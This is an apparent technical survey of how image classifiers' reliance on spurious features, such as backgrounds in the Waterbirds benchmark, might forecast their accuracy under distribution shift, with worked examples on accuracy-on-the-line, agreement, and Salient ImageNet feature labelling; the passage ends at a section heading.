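# Measuring a classifier's reliance on spurious features to forecast its accuracy under distribution shift

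## What a reliance score measures and what it should forecast

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. Developers train it on labelled pictures and judge it by its accuracy, the share of new pictures that it labels correctly. The new pictures usually come from the same collection as the training set, and accuracy on them is called *in-distribution accuracy*. *Shifted accuracy* is accuracy on pictures whose mix or appearance differs from the training data. It tends to be lower, often because the network has learned cues that merely accompany the object. In an example from *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022), many training photographs of otters contain water, and a classifier that associates water with the label may do worse on an otter on land.

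Researchers have devised scores that measure this dependence. *Reliance* is how much a classifier's output depends on a given feature of the picture, and the *audited classifier* is the one whose accuracy under shift we want to forecast. The hope is to compute a reliance score before anyone has collected pictures from the new setting, and to use it to forecast the classifier's accuracy there.

### Core, spurious and neural features

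Most of the vocabulary comes from *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021). A *core feature* is a visual attribute that is always part of the object the class names. A *spurious feature* is one that often appears with the object without being part of it, such as fingers in pictures of band-aids. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the class. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) describes an attribute, probably mountains, that is spurious for Alpine ibex, ski and marmot but core for valley and volcano.

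A classifier can use a spurious feature without harm. Singla and colleagues point out that a flame is good evidence for a matchstick, particularly when its glare hides the stick. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the literature and found that researchers call a correlation spurious on at least four grounds: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails to generalise, a person would not use it, or it is socially harmful. Singla and Feizi's definition is about relevance, but accuracy under shift depends on whether correlations generalise. A cue that lies outside the object but accompanies it everywhere is spurious by their definition, yet relying on it will never lower the classifier's accuracy.

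A *neural feature* is the activation of one unit in a network's penultimate layer, which feeds the final linear classifier. Core and spurious features, by contrast, are in the image itself. Each image produces one number per unit (2,048 in the ResNet-50, a common image network, that Singla and Feizi used), and the final layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these numbers, with a separate set of weights for each class. People can often match a neural feature to a core or spurious feature by looking at the images that activate the unit most, but the match is their judgement and can be wrong.

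### Birds on water and on land

The standard small example is Waterbirds, a benchmark from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, from landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of ocean, lake or forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds have a land background. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one.

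A *group* is a combination of class and spurious attribute, so there are four groups here. The 4,795 training images comprise 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. (The counts come from *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), which lists them against the wrong groups; the 95% rule gives the correct order.) The two large groups, in which the background matches the bird, are the majority groups, and the two small ones are the minority groups.

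*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy over the groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to minimise the average loss and got 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% worst-group accuracy. The average alone would not have revealed the low accuracy on the worst group. They also trained two networks for a single pass over the data, one to minimise the average loss and the other to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst. The two networks had almost the same average (in-distribution) accuracy, 93.8% and 93.2%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7% for the first and 86.0% for the second.

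Methods designed for Waterbirds can now do well on it. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, report worst-group accuracy above 90% even when the training set has no minority images. Ordinary training still does poorly, with worst-group accuracy of 57.3% in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), against 85.8% for training that uses the true group labels. Results on Waterbirds also don't always carry over to other benchmarks. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, even though Waterbirds passes their three tests of a valid benchmark: ordinary training does poorly on some groups, competing methods get distinguishable results, and methods rank similarly on benchmarks of similar difficulty.

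### How a change in the mix changes accuracy

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of group accuracies:

overall accuracy = sum over groups of (group's share of the images × accuracy on that group)

*Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) defines average accuracy this way, using group shares from the training set. Sagawa and colleagues use the same formula to calculate in-distribution accuracy. Their test set puts half of each kind of bird on each background so that the rare groups have enough images to measure, and they then weight the four group accuracies by the training shares.

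A simple example with two invented models shows the effect of a changed mix. The images fall into two groups, those with the spurious cue and those without it. In the original data, 80% of images have the cue.

| | Accuracy with cue | Accuracy without cue | Overall, cue in 80% | Overall, cue in 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 65% | 85% | 72.5% |
| Model B | 86% | 81% | 85% | 82.5% |

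When 80% of images carry the cue, as they do in-distribution, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 65 = 85 for model A and 0.8 × 86 + 0.2 × 81 = 85 for model B. No amount of in-distribution testing can distinguish the two models by overall accuracy alone. If only 30% of images carry the cue, A falls to 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 65 = 72.5, while B falls only to 0.3 × 86 + 0.7 × 81 = 82.5.

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) derives a shortcut for two groups, in which the change in average loss equals the change in one group's share times the difference in loss between the groups. The cue's share drops by 50 points, so A, with a gap of 25 points, loses 12.5 points, and B, with a gap of 5, loses 2.5. Reliance can also help. If the cue became universal, A would score 90% and B 86%. Forecasting the shifted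 accuracy therefore requires both the gap and the new share, or at least the direction in which the share moves.

With more than two groups, the equality becomes a bound. Kim and colleagues show that accuracy can change by at most the distance between the two mixes (half the sum of the absolute changes in share) times the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups. For example, the ordinary Waterbirds network has 97.3% average and 60.0% worst-group accuracy. If the proportion of waterbirds stays the same but each kind of bird is split evenly between the backgrounds, the distance between the mixes is 0.45. The best and worst groups differ by at most 40 points, so accuracy can drop by at most 18 points.

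All of this assumes that only the groups' shares change, while the images within each group stay the same. This is called *subpopulation shift*. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, separates it from domain generalisation, in which the test data come from domains absent in training. Waterbirds satisfies the assumption because one procedure made all its images. In a real deployment, the landbirds may sit in desert scrub or the camera may be different. The accuracy within each group then changes too, and the old group accuracies no longer give the right answer, even if the new shares are known exactly. *Change is Hard* (2023) includes a borderline case among its four basic types of subpopulation shift, in which an attribute missing from the training data appears at test time. The formula still holds there, but the training data contain nothing from which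 to estimate the new group's accuracy.

### Learning a feature and relying on it

Training data largely determine how wide the gap between groups becomes. Kim and colleagues prove, for an idealised case with one binary cue, that when training minimises average loss, the minority group's excess loss never shrinks as the majority's share grows. Kirichenko and colleagues saw the same pattern on their own versions of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy fell from 91.9% to 73.8% to 38.4% as the share of training images whose background matched the bird rose from 50% to 95% to 100%.

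They then tested the same networks on birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy was between 93.7% and 94.7% for all three. Even the network trained without any images of waterbirds on land could recognise the bird when the forest background was removed, though the background overrode the bird when it was present. Showing that a network can detect a feature, for instance by training a small classifier on its activations, is therefore poor evidence that its output depends on that feature, which is what a reliance score has to measure.

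This can be done almost exactly with synthetic data. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated inputs from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. They ran the trained network on a grid of 900 points where the two numbers vary independently. Their reliance score is how closely the network's decisions follow a rule that uses only the shortcut, minus how closely they follow a rule that uses only the core feature, so it lies between −1 and +1. When the two features are correlated, even the best possible classifier uses the shortcut to some degree, so they subtract that classifier's reliance from the network's and report the excess. Real photographs can't be laid out on such a grid, so scores for real classifiers use various substitutes for it.

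### Whose internals

Papers in this area often describe their scores as internal or based on interpretability, but these descriptions cover quite different methods. In the spuriosity rankings of Wang and colleagues, the neural features belong to a *surrogate network*, which is separate from the classifier being audited. The surrogate has had adversarial training (training on images altered on purpose to fool it), which makes its units easier for people to interpret. Suppose one unit responds to water. Sorting the waterbird pictures by that unit's activation puts birds on lakes at the top and birds in forests at the bottom. The researcher then shows the audited classifier pictures from both ends and records how many it gets right. Wang and colleagues did this for 89 classifiers with one surrogate.

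The procedure uses the surrogate's features to choose images and needs only the audited classifier's outputs on them. It is a behavioural test designed with internal information from the surrogate, so it works on classifiers whose own internals are unavailable. However, if no unit of the surrogate responds to some cue, or a person mislabels the unit that does, the audited classifier can depend heavily on that cue without its score showing it.

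A reliance score can also be computed from the audited classifier's own weights and representations, for example by measuring how much weight its final layer puts on activations that vary with the background. This requires access to the network's parameters, but in principle it could reveal a dependence that the available test images never trigger. Such a score is less directly related to accuracy, which is measured from the classifier's outputs.

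### The question as an experiment

A reliance score computed without shifted data is useful if adding it to in-distribution measurements improves forecasts of accuracy on shifted data. To test this, one records the in-distribution accuracy and reliance score of each classifier in a set, and only then measures its accuracy on shifted data. The first forecast uses in-distribution measurements alone, and the second also uses the score. The second should have the smaller error on classifiers that were not used to fit either forecast. The first can be hard to beat, since shifted accuracy often rises almost linearly with in-distribution accuracy.

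Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*. They define a "marker" as any single number computed from a network and its in-distribution data, so accuracy counts as one, and compare how well different markers forecast generalisation. Their geometric markers did better than accuracy, but the shift was to entirely new classes, so the finding may not hold for familiar birds on unfamiliar backgrounds. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues for using interpretability to predict behaviour on new data, but still describes detecting generalisation failures as a significant open challenge.

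A fair comparison lets the in-distribution forecast use all the in-distribution data and labels available. If the groups are labelled and each has plenty of held-out images, the weighted average above already forecasts accuracy for any mix of groups, and a reliance score can add little as long as the images within each group stay the same. A score could add more when the groups are unknown or the rare ones are tiny. With 56 held-out images, for example, a measured accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

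Shifted data can also leak into the reliance score. The Waterbirds validation set, unlike the training set, is balanced across backgrounds, so anyone who tunes a score on it has already used shifted data. Sagawa and colleagues warn that an ordinary validation set would not be balanced this way. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* similarly criticizes training methods that are presented as needing no group labels but use labelled validation data to decide when to intervene.

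The scores fall into three families. Spuriosity rankings sort each class's images by how strongly a surrogate's spurious features respond, and the score is the difference in the audited classifier's accuracy between the highest- and lowest-ranked images. Noise tests corrupt the core or the spurious part of an image and compare how much accuracy remains. The masks that locate these parts come from a surrogate's activations in Singla and Feizi's work and from object outlines in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022). Weight-based scores estimate reliance from the audited classifier's own final layer and representations. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) gives this approach some theoretical support by splitting worst-group error into the classifier's reliance on spurious components and its reliance on core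 ones.

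## What in-distribution accuracy already forecasts

The simplest forecast of a classifier's accuracy under distribution shift uses only its in-distribution accuracy, and for many shifts it is hard to improve on. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to large neural networks, and tested them on ordinary and shifted images. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Where it holds, a reliance score can only help predict the small deviations from the line.

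### Fitting the line and reading effective robustness

To fit the line, Miller and colleagues train many models on the same training set, varying the architecture, the random seed, the training settings and the amount of data. They test each model on both sets of images and plot it as one point. Before drawing the line they stretch both axes with the *probit transform*, written Φ⁻¹, which turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a straight line in plain percentages would run into a ceiling. The probit scale has no ceiling, and the models lie closer to a line on it. The forecast is

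Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b

where the slope a and the intercept b come from the fit.

The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation between models that the line explains. It was 0.996 for 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and tested on ImageNet-V2, a test set built by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure. It was 0.984 for satellite images taken in later years than the training images. The fit was looser for animal photographs from new camera traps, with an R² of 0.881 for models first trained on ImageNet and 0.536 for models trained from scratch, and the two kinds of model followed different lines. On the small-image benchmark CIFAR-10, longer training, more data or different settings moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

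Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309 to 50 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2. A model with 76% in-distribution accuracy has a probit of 0.706. The line predicts a probit of 0.946 × 0.706 − 0.309 = 0.359 on the shifted images, which converts back to 64.0% accuracy. If the model scores 68% on those images, its *effective robustness* is 4 points, the amount by which its accuracy exceeds the prediction. The line is fitted to models trained only on in-distribution data, and a model trained the same way will usually have an effective robustness close to zero when the fit is this tight. Models trained on other data can deviate from the line. Miller and colleagues found that ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 images with no further training followed a separate line, on which accuracy fell less under the shift.

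A reliance score therefore has to forecast effective robustness. A score that correlates with shifted accuracy only because better models get better scores adds nothing to the forecast from in-distribution accuracy.

Miller and colleagues also offer a simplified theory of why the line appears. They replace images with points in d dimensions, where each of two classes forms a round Gaussian cloud. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α, multiplies their width by γ, and pushes the centres some distance in a random direction. For any linear classifier trained without knowledge of that direction, the probit of shifted accuracy is close to α/γ times the probit of in-distribution accuracy, and the typical deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. When d is large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one a classifier uses, so the push hardly affects the classifier.

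The argument depends on the shift being unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can become highly non-linear if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift. A shift in a spurious cue is closer to this case than to a random shift, because it moves the images along a direction the classifiers learned to use in training.

The line also failed on some real data. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides in which the shifted images come from a new hospital, models with 95% in-distribution accuracy ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy on the shifted images. In-distribution accuracy was therefore almost useless for predicting accuracy at the new hospital.

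### Agreement in place of labels

Fitting the line requires labelled shifted images, at least for the models that define it, and anyone who has those could test the audited classifier on them. Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line without those labels. They measure *agreement*, the share of images to which two networks give the same label, correct or not. When accuracy is on the line, the agreement of pairs of neural networks is too, and the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept. They call this *agreement on the line*. The slopes and intercepts did not match for other kinds of model, such as random forests.

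The procedure needs labelled in-distribution images, unlabelled shifted images and at least three networks. One measures each network's in-distribution accuracy, then the agreement of every pair on both sets of images, and fits a line through the pairs. The simpler version of the method puts a network's in-distribution accuracy into this line. The better version also uses the network's own agreement with the others. If all quantities are probits, then for each pair

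average shifted accuracy = shifted agreement + a × (average in-distribution accuracy − in-distribution agreement)

where both averages are over the two networks. Each pair supplies one such equation, and least squares finds the shifted accuracies that fit all the equations best.

The forecasts were off by an average of 2.06 percentage points on ImageNet-V2 and 1.30 on the satellite images. The error was larger on CIFAR-10.2, a remake of the CIFAR-10 test set, at 3.93 points. The slope there was 0.839 for agreement and 0.768 for accuracy. For a network with 95% in-distribution accuracy, the agreement line gives a forecast of 87.6%, while the accuracy line gives 83.6%.

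Forecasting doesn't require a large collection of networks. Baek and colleagues also used checkpoints saved during a single training run, and the average forecast error was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 (another remake) and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2.

The method also lets a user check, without labels, whether to trust its forecasts. On Camelyon17 and the camera-trap images, neither accuracy nor agreement falls on a tight line, and the R² for agreement is 0.226 and 0.424, respectively. A user who saw these low values would know to distrust the forecasts, which were off by about 5 points. The check works for these shifts because the linear trend is weak for both accuracy and agreement.

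### Spurious correlations bend the line

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied the kind of shift that reliance scores are meant for. They trained 500 models on each of six datasets in which a majority subpopulation made up, for example, 90% of the training images and a minority 10%. The shifted test set was split evenly between the two. Three of the datasets, including Waterbirds, contained a spurious correlation, such as cats appearing mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. In the other three, the minority was rare but unrelated to the class.

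With M for majority accuracy and m for minority accuracy, the weighted average from the previous section gives

in-distribution accuracy = 0.9M + 0.1m
shifted accuracy = 0.5M + 0.5m

and so shifted accuracy = in-distribution accuracy − 0.4 × (M − m). If the gap M − m were the same for every model, the points would lie on a straight line.

When Liang and colleagues plotted minority accuracy against majority accuracy, the points followed a curve that they call a "moon shape". In the datasets with spurious correlations, minority accuracy fell along part of the curve while majority accuracy rose. Suppose the majority group makes up 90% of the in-distribution data and 50% of the shifted data. A model with 95% majority accuracy and 70% minority accuracy then has 92.5% accuracy in distribution and 82.5% under shift. A model with 97% majority accuracy and 62% minority accuracy has higher in-distribution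 accuracy, at 93.5%, but lower shifted accuracy, at 79.5%. With these group shares, in-distribution accuracy rises and shifted accuracy falls whenever minority accuracy falls by between 1 and 9 points for each point that majority accuracy gains. With a smaller fall both accuracies rise, and with a larger one both drop.

The probit transform straightened the curve for the datasets without spurious correlations but not for those with them. To test the cause, Liang and colleagues built versions of one dataset that differed only in how strongly the spurious feature correlated with the label. Each version had 10,000 training images, the same class sizes and the same split between majority and minority. The relation curved more as the correlation grew stronger. The curve persisted across architectures and training lengths, in models trained from scratch, and with GroupDRO, a method from Sagawa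 and colleagues that minimises the loss of the worst group.

A curve can still support a forecast if models fall close to it, and Liang and colleagues stress that they do in their case. But finding the curve requires labelled images from both subpopulations, and it may not hold for models trained to minimise a different loss, as the two Waterbirds networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained for one epoch show.

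Agreement doesn't solve this problem. In the datasets with spurious correlations, agreement between models also followed a moon shape, but it lay above the accuracy curve, so forecasts from agreement are systematically too high. Models that have learned the same background cue make the same mistakes, which count as agreement. The bend might warn a careful user, but fitting a curve instead of a line would not remove the bias. In the datasets without spurious correlations, agreement and accuracy matched almost perfectly.

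### Memorised label noise turns the slope negative

Higher in-distribution accuracy sometimes goes with lower shifted accuracy across a whole set of models. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced this pattern by putting wrong labels in the training set. Their first dataset was Colored MNIST, in which handwritten digits are split into two classes, those below 5 and the rest, and colour usually matches class. They flipped a share of the labels at random and trained small networks until they fit the whole training set, including the wrong labels. The shifted test set had clean labels and a weaker link between colour and class. With little label noise, in-distribution and shifted accuracy rose together, but with more noise, shifted accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose.

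They then fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was correlated with the label. Without label noise, the relation was positive. When they added label noise with a probability of 0.5, the relation was inverse among networks that fitted every training label, and positive but weaker among networks that did not fit all the noise, for example because of early stopping. The reversal depended on the spurious correlation, but the correlation alone did not cause it on either dataset. A noise level of 0.5 is extreme, and developers who clean their labels or stop training early are unlikely to see so strong an effect.

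Sanyal and colleagues explain the mechanism with a linear classifier. Some features carry the signal, many others are irrelevant to the class, and the shift changes only the irrelevant ones. To memorise a mislabelled example, the classifier has to put weight on irrelevant features that happen to single it out. Each weight may be tiny and do little harm in-distribution, but the effects add up when a shift moves many of these features in an unfavourable direction.

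Suppose that 1,000 irrelevant features each have a weight of 0.01, and the shift moves each by 0.2 on average (with a standard deviation of 1) in the direction that lowers the classifier's score. The score then falls by an average of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 2, enough to flip a correctly classified example with a score of 1. With these invented values, the probability of a flip is at least 99.3% by their theorem.

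In the simulations, larger training sets always raised in-distribution accuracy, but with label noise they lowered accuracy under distribution shift, because at a fixed noise rate a larger set contains more mislabelled examples for the classifier to memorise.

### Shifted averages that hide a negative relation

A close linear fit between in-distribution and shifted accuracy can also hide a failure, because shifted accuracy is an average over many images. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for subsets of the shifted images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. Their method, OODSelect, starts from a record of which models classify which shifted images correctly. It gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusts the weights by gradient descent to make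 accuracy on the selected images correlate as negatively as possible with in-distribution accuracy. A penalty keeps the subset near a chosen size. They trained 710 to 4,200 models per dataset, using some to select the images and others to measure the correlation.

On camera-trap photographs from a new location, the correlation across models between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.89 over all the images but −0.77 on a subset of about 1,000 (16%). On chest X-rays from a hospital system absent from training, it was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 out of 71,433 (77%). For overall accuracy on these X-rays to rise with in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the other 23% must rise more than three times as steeply as it falls on the subset. Some models that did best at one hospital did worst on up to 75% of patients at another, according to MIT EECS's *Why it’s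 critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a news article on the study.

The largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower contained about 41% of the images from one of the Camelyon17 hospitals, 30% of VLCS (photographs from four collections) and only 6% of PACS, where the shifted images are sketches.

Since the method looks for negative correlations, we would expect it to find some by chance. Testing on held-out models guards against this, and the result was weaker but still held when the models used to select the images and those used for testing came from different architecture families. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected subsets aren't just collections of hard or mislabelled images.

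The evidence that spurious features are the cause is weaker. Only the X-rays had enough patient information to check, and their subset differed from the full set in sex, race and some clinical findings. Salaudeen and colleagues could not identify which cue the models used. The method also cannot forecast accuracy, because it needs labels for the shifted images.

A reliance score could fail to forecast average accuracy under distribution shift and still forecast accuracy on a subset of the shifted data, so testing it only against the average might lead one to dismiss a useful score.

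How much a reliance score can add also depends on the benchmark. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derived the conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when they hold. They found that most leading benchmarks still show the line, which suggests that these benchmarks don't test such reliance. In-distribution accuracy will be very hard to beat on those benchmarks, while a reliance score has more room to improve on it on the few where the line fails. Testing on only one kind could make a score look useless or valuable, so a fair comparison needs both.

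### Worst-class accuracy and other in-distribution measurements

Average accuracy is only one in-distribution measure, and the gap between it and worst-group accuracy varies widely between datasets. In the benchmark by Joshi and colleagues, ordinary training reached 97.8% average accuracy and 80.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, 96.4% and 56.8% on UrbanCars (cars that appear with typical backgrounds and objects), and 96.0% and 29.3% on SpuCoSun (scenes with generated objects added). They had chosen the training settings for worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels. For the methods they compared, the worst settings within the recommended ranges reached at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy of the best settings.

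When there are no group labels, *worst-class accuracy*, the lowest accuracy over the classes, can substitute for worst-group accuracy. *Change is Hard* recommends it for choosing between models and reports that it works surprisingly well. A class's accuracy is the weighted average of its groups' accuracies, so worst-group accuracy can never be higher than worst-class accuracy. A low worst-class accuracy therefore guarantees that some group has low accuracy, but a group can still have low accuracy when worst-class accuracy is high.

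Waterbirds shows why worst-class accuracy can work as a forecast. Ordinary training usually produces the lowest accuracy on images of waterbirds on land. This group has 56 of the 4,795 training images, but it belongs to the smaller class, which has 1,113. If accuracy on the group drops by 20 points and nothing else changes, average accuracy drops by 0.2 points and waterbird accuracy by 1.0. Worst-class accuracy is about four times as sensitive as average accuracy because the class is smaller than the dataset.

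Even so, a 20-point difference in the group's accuracy changes overall accuracy by only about one point. With 1,113 test images and an accuracy of 95%, the margin of error is about 1.3 points, so the difference could go undetected. If group labels exist, it is better to measure the group's accuracy directly, even with only 56 images.

The advantage of worst-class accuracy shrinks further when the classes are balanced and the minority groups are tiny. In SpuCoSun, the four classes are equally large, and each minority group makes up 0.5% of its class. A classifier that got every image in one of these groups wrong would lose only half a percentage point of accuracy on that class. Worst-class accuracy is most useful when the worst group is a substantial part of a small class. It can help rank models, but it does not estimate their accuracy under a particular shift.

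### What each forecast requires

A reliance score may be worth having even if it forecasts less accurately than another method, because it uses different information. Spuriosity gaps and noise tests don't need images from the new setting, unlike the accuracy line and the agreement line. But their scores are not accuracies, so converting one into a forecast in percent requires knowing how it related to accuracy under shift in other models, as the accuracy line also does.

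All of the methods below need in-distribution images with class labels.

| Forecast | Group labels | Images from the new setting | People to annotate features | Other comparable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy, to rank models | No | None | No | No |
| Accuracy line | No | Labelled | No | Yes, to fit the line |
| Agreement line | No | Unlabelled | No | Yes, at least three in all, or checkpoints from one training run |
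| Group accuracies weighted by new shares | Yes | None, but the new shares must be known | No, beyond the group labels | No |
| Worst-class accuracy, to rank models | No | None | No | No |
| Spuriosity gap | No | None | Yes, to label a surrogate's neural features | Only to turn the gap into an accuracy |
| Noise tests | No | None | Yes, to label features or outline objects | Only to turn the score into an accuracy |

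## Finding the features and labelling them core or spurious

Spuriosity rankings and mask-based noise tests both need a list of which cues belong to each class's object and which only accompany it. In much of the earlier work, people first guessed the cues and then labelled images for them, so a cue that nobody guessed went untested. Singla and Feizi instead start with units from a trained surrogate network, show people the images that activate each unit most, and ask whether the highlighted cue is part of the object. This takes five short questions per class, which is manageable, unlike inspecting all of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training photographs.

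### Why the surrogate has adversarial training

Adversarial training searches for the small change to each image that raises the network's loss most, then trains the network to lower its loss on the altered image. The training of Singla and Feizi's surrogate allows changes up to a length of 3 (the square root of the summed squared changes to all colour values). A change of length 3, spread evenly over a standard 224 × 224 image, moves each colour value by less than 1% of its range.

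Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that adversarial training makes a network's units easier to interpret. They altered images to increase one unit's activation at a time. The results mostly looked meaningless to people when the network was an ordinary one, but adversarially trained networks produced recognisable patterns, and a given unit produced the same pattern whatever the starting image. They also found that an ordinary network can give almost identical penultimate-layer activations to two images that look nothing alike. Their explanation is that a network forced to ignore small pixel changes, which people don't notice, is pushed towards features closer to the ones people use.

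The training lowers accuracy. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) measured Singla and Feizi's surrogate at 57.9% on ImageNet, against 81.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The surrogate would be a poor classifier to deploy, but it only has to detect cues.

### Choosing five units per class

The surrogate has 2,048 units and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so people can't inspect every combination. Singla and Feizi rank the units for each class by importance:

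importance of unit j for class i = (mean activation of unit j on training images that the surrogate assigns to class i) × (weight of unit j in class i's score)

A class's score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so each unit's importance is its average contribution to the score on those images. The importances of all 2,048 units add up to the class's average score minus the constant. Suppose a water unit has a mean activation of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5 for otter, while a whisker unit has a mean activation of 0.4 and a weight of 1.0. Their importances are 0.45 and 0.40, so the water unit ranks higher although its weight is half as large. People then inspect the five units with the highest importance.

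An earlier method chose the units that carried the most information about the network's mistakes. It could miss a cue that helps the network classify every image correctly, and test accuracy doesn't reveal such a cue either. The importance formula avoids this problem because it doesn't use mistakes.

This ranking averages over all the images of a class, so it can understate a strong cue that appears in only a few of them. For example, suppose two units each have a weight of 1. One has an activation of 0.5 on every image of the class, and the other has an activation of 2 on 15% of the images and 0 on the rest. The second unit has a mean activation of only 0.3 and ranks lower, although it contributes four times as much to the score on the images where its cue appears.

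### What the crowd workers see

The network computes a unit's activation by averaging a coarse grid of values, 7 × 7 for a ResNet-50 on a standard image. Singla and Feizi rescale this grid to run from 0 to 1 and enlarge it to the size of the image. The result is a *neural activation map*, which can be laid over the photograph in colour as a heatmap. Each grid cell covers about 32 × 32 pixels, so the map shows roughly where a cue is but not its outline. Rescaling also gives the map a bright spot even if the image barely activates the unit, so the maps are only informative for images that activate it strongly.

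A heatmap sometimes covers two things at once, such as a cougar and the wires in front of it. To show which one the unit responds to, Singla and Feizi add a *feature attack*, which alters the photograph over 25 steps to raise the unit's activation. The allowed change is 500, far more than the 3 used in training, so the cue becomes visibly exaggerated. In the cougar picture, the attack amplifies the wires.

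Workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw five images for each pair of class and unit. These were the images that activated the unit most among those the surrogate assigned to the class, and each came with a heatmap and a feature attack. The workers also saw the class's name and definition, links to Wikipedia and three sample photographs. They chose whether the highlighted region was on the main object, a separate object or the background, and gave a reason and a confidence rating. Five workers judged each pair. If at least three chose the main object, the feature counted as core for that class, and otherwise as spurious.

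The wording of the question affects which features workers label as spurious. Singla and Feizi first defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the class label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog is still recognisable without them. In the final version, workers judge only whether the attribute is part of the object, so a core label doesn't imply that the object would be unrecognisable without that attribute.

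Some votes are close. Wang and colleagues show the workers' answers for one unit and the class Alpine ibex. Two workers chose the main object, and one of them wrote that the leg and head were in focus. Two others chose the background, and one chose a separate object and described the focus as a mountain. The feature was labelled spurious by three votes to two, but the label doesn't record the margin.

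A wrong label can either hide or exaggerate a classifier's reliance on spurious cues. If workers label a core unit spurious, the lowest-ranked images will be those in which the object itself is hard to see, and the classifier will seem to rely on a spurious cue when it only needs to see the object.

### How many features are spurious

Singla and Feizi began with 232 classes, picked mainly for very high or very low accuracy. Workers judged five features for each class and labelled 160 of the 1,160 class-feature pairs (13.8%) spurious. In total, 93 classes had at least one spurious feature, and all five were spurious for space bar, miniskirt and seatbelt.

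Singla and colleagues then applied the same procedure to the other 768 classes, paying 137 workers about $1,920 in total ($0.10 per answer) for 19,200 answers. Over all 1,000 classes, 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs (12.6%) were spurious and the rest were core. At least one feature was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15. The 12.6% is close to the first study's percentage, so choosing extreme classes for that study seems to have made little difference.

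Only those 357 classes have a spuriosity score. For the other 643, the procedure found no spurious feature among the top five, but these classes may still have spurious features ranked lower. The first study found spurious features at every rank from first to fifth, and more often at the fourth and fifth, so there are probably many more at rank six and beyond.

### Core for one class, spurious for another

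Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the class. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a unit that responds to flowers is core for daisy and spurious for monarch butterfly. Of the spurious features they studied, 63.8% are also core for some other class. An auditor therefore needs a separate list of spurious units for each class, and deleting a unit to make a classifier more reliable can harm the classes for which it is core.

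Some of the overlap may come from the surrogate rather than the photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that 2,048 units have to serve 1,000 classes, and that some units have core and spurious labels for several classes whose images look quite different. Such a unit may respond to different things in different classes. The overlap figure alone doesn't distinguish it from a unit that responds to a real shared cue, such as the flowers in images of daisies and butterflies.

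### Whether the heatmaps hold up on more images

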